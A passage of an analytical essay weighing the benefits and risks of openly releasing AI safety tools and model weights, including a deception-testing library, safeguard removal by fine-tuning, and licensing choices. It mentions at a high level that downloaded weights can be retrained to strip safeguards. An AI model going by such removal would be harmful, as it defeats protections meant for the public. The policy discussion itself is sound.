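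The worked example uses the same kind of reasoning. Anyone who gives a safety tool less credit because companies would have built it anyway should also give it less blame for capability gains that companies would have made anyway. Companies are more likely to make the capability gains without outside help, because more capable models earn them money, while safety tests often take up their time. This is a reason to share safety tools widely, as long as they speed up capability gains only slightly.

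In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) worries more about competition than speed. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to add a safety mechanism to a finished system. With rivals close behind, it can't pause, or accept a mechanism that makes the system much slower, without losing its place to a less careful developer.

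Bostrom objects mainly to sharing scientific advances and source code. He thinks openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much else. This supports publishing Plumbline's deception tests, but it less clearly supports publishing a general testing library that helps a developer find and fix its model's weaknesses in mathematics. Bostrom also thought early openness might do little harm because the information would spread anyway before advanced AI arrived, but this is harder to believe now than it was in 2017.

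Even a pure safety tool could do harm if only careful companies used it. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that cautious companies adopt new safety standards and slow down, which lets reckless ones take the lead. The effect depends on how much the tool slows its users. A test that takes an afternoon won't change who is ahead, but one that delays every release by three months might. According to the post, this danger arises when no strong policy movement accompanies safety research. A law that required every company to run the same tests would remove the careful companies' disadvantage.

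Companies can also use a project to increase their own power. Widder and colleagues argue that some companies use open AI to set standards for the field while benefiting from contributors' free labour. Suppose an AI company stops paying for its own testing library because Plumbline's volunteers maintain a better one. The company can spend the savings on more safety tests or on training a more powerful model.

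Some volunteers won't mind, because they wanted safer models and got them. The objection is stronger when one company also decides what the project does next, as NVIDIA does with garak. Widder and colleagues argue that open code and models can't by themselves reduce the power of companies that own the computing resources needed to train and run large AI systems. They take no position on whether openness is good or bad in general.

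### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, a risk that testing tools mostly don't carry. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that nobody can ensure every copy of a published model receives safety updates.

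A licence offers little protection against deliberate misuse. A criminal who plans to attack a hospital's computers won't be put off by a ban on illegal use, and needs to download the model only once. A restrictive licence might cut the number of businesses using the model from 10,000 to 100 without changing the criminal's access. The developer can prevent this kind of misuse only by withholding the weights or by making the safeguards harder to remove, for instance by filtering the training data.

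*Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests a compromise in case open models catch up with closed ones. Developers would have to wait a fixed period before releasing a model's weights, and defenders could use the model in the meantime, perhaps through an online interface. Security researchers already do something similar when they give a software company time to fix a flaw before disclosing the flaw publicly.

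According to the *International AI Safety Report*, broad agreement has emerged that people should judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it raises or lowers a danger compared with what is already available. A weak model adds little risk if criminals can already download a better one. Marginal risk is hard to measure, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

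### Did Llama 2 help safety more than capability?

In 2023, two participants in an online debate about open models made an early attempt to measure the balance. They skimmed summaries of about 20 papers that cited Meta's Llama 2 and judged which kind of work each paper helped more.

| Judgement | Papers |
|---|---|
| Helped safety more | about 7 |
| Helped capability more | about 5 |
| Favoured neither | about 8 |

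One of them took this as slight evidence that Llama 2 had done more good than harm so far, but the evidence is very weak. If each of the 12 papers that leaned one way or the other had been equally likely to favour safety or capability, safety would have led by at least this much 39% of the time. The count gives every paper the same weight, although one important training method could matter more than ten minor safety papers. A paper can also cite Llama 2 without using it.

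Miller and colleagues later looked more carefully at how people use open models. Of the 100 most-cited papers that mentioned Llama 2 in their title or abstract, 58 used it in ways that required the weights. They did the same for seven other model families, which gave the 258 papers mentioned earlier. In 67% of these, researchers fine-tuned a model, and in 27% they examined its internal workings. By contrast, in 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers.

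Miller and colleagues sorted the papers by what people did with a model, not by why they did it, so their fine-tuning and examination categories don't correspond to capability and safety work. Researchers often fine-tuned a model to improve its knowledge, as with a chemistry model that beat GPT-4 on many tasks, but people can also fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests. One group used its access to a model's internals to design images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time, which both defenders and attackers can learn from.

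*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of research findings about models, provides similar evidence. In papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR, it found almost no interventional findings (results from changing something and observing the effect) about closed models, and many more about open-weight models. Access to weights clearly makes some kinds of safety research possible, along with the corresponding capability research.

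The 60 or more safety studies counted by *Position* are evidence of gains in safety, but they don't show how those gains compare with gains in capability. The same paper reports about 15,800 citations for the original Llama paper, so the safety studies are a small fraction of the work that cites it. Another project, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, used a language model to score 477 safety papers and blog posts by how much each depended on having a highly capable model. The scores show whether safety research needs capable models, but not whether releasing one helps safety more than capability. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison with a larger sample.

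### Howard's case for wide access and Lemmer-Webber's for copyleft

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, makes one of the strongest arguments for wide access. Howard, a machine learning researcher and teacher, points out that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, just as nobody can make a computer that is impossible to misuse. The only way to prevent misuse is to limit most people to a narrow service, such as a chat window. But then the few people with full access become much more powerful than everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. Others will try to steal the model or train their own.

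Howard would rather give everyone full access and rely on defenders outnumbering attackers. He argues that if experts in computer security and biological weapons could study the best models and share their work, they would find more threats than a handful of people at one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that open weights make it more likely that someone will find harmful flaws, but adds that this is "not guaranteed". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that testers can imitate attacks more realistically when they have the same tools as an attacker.

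Having more defenders doesn't help much if attack is far easier than defence. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered microbe that is cheap to make but extremely expensive to protect against. If thousands of groups could make one, a single reckless group would be enough to cause a disaster. Howard's argument is more convincing for software flaws, which a defender can often repair in a day.

Howard was arguing against government controls on developing models, not against copyleft, and the argument is stronger against some licences than others. A non-commercial licence would exclude security companies, which employ many of the defenders Howard has in mind, but the AGPL would not.

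Lemmer-Webber, a free-software programmer, argues for restriction. Free and open-source code has spread enormously, yet people have less control over their computers and phones than before. Lemmer-Webber attributes this to companies using permissively licensed code as a "stepping stone" to products that users can't inspect or change. A project can therefore be in millions of devices without achieving what its contributors wanted. Copyleft may attract fewer companies, but it keeps the versions they distribute open.

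The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Android is built on GPL-licensed Linux, but copyleft on that part did not keep the rest of the product open, and many Android phones are still locked down.

Lemmer-Webber advocates copyleft but considers permissive licences an excellent strategy for tools that programmers use to build other software. Plumbline is closer to such a tool than to a program like the image editor GIMP, so even Lemmer-Webber might choose a permissive licence for it. Copyleft would make more sense if companies gave Plumbline to their customers so they could check a model before trusting it. Without copyleft, a company could remove the tests its model fails and distribute a closed version that shows only passes. With it, customers could see from the source code which tests were missing.
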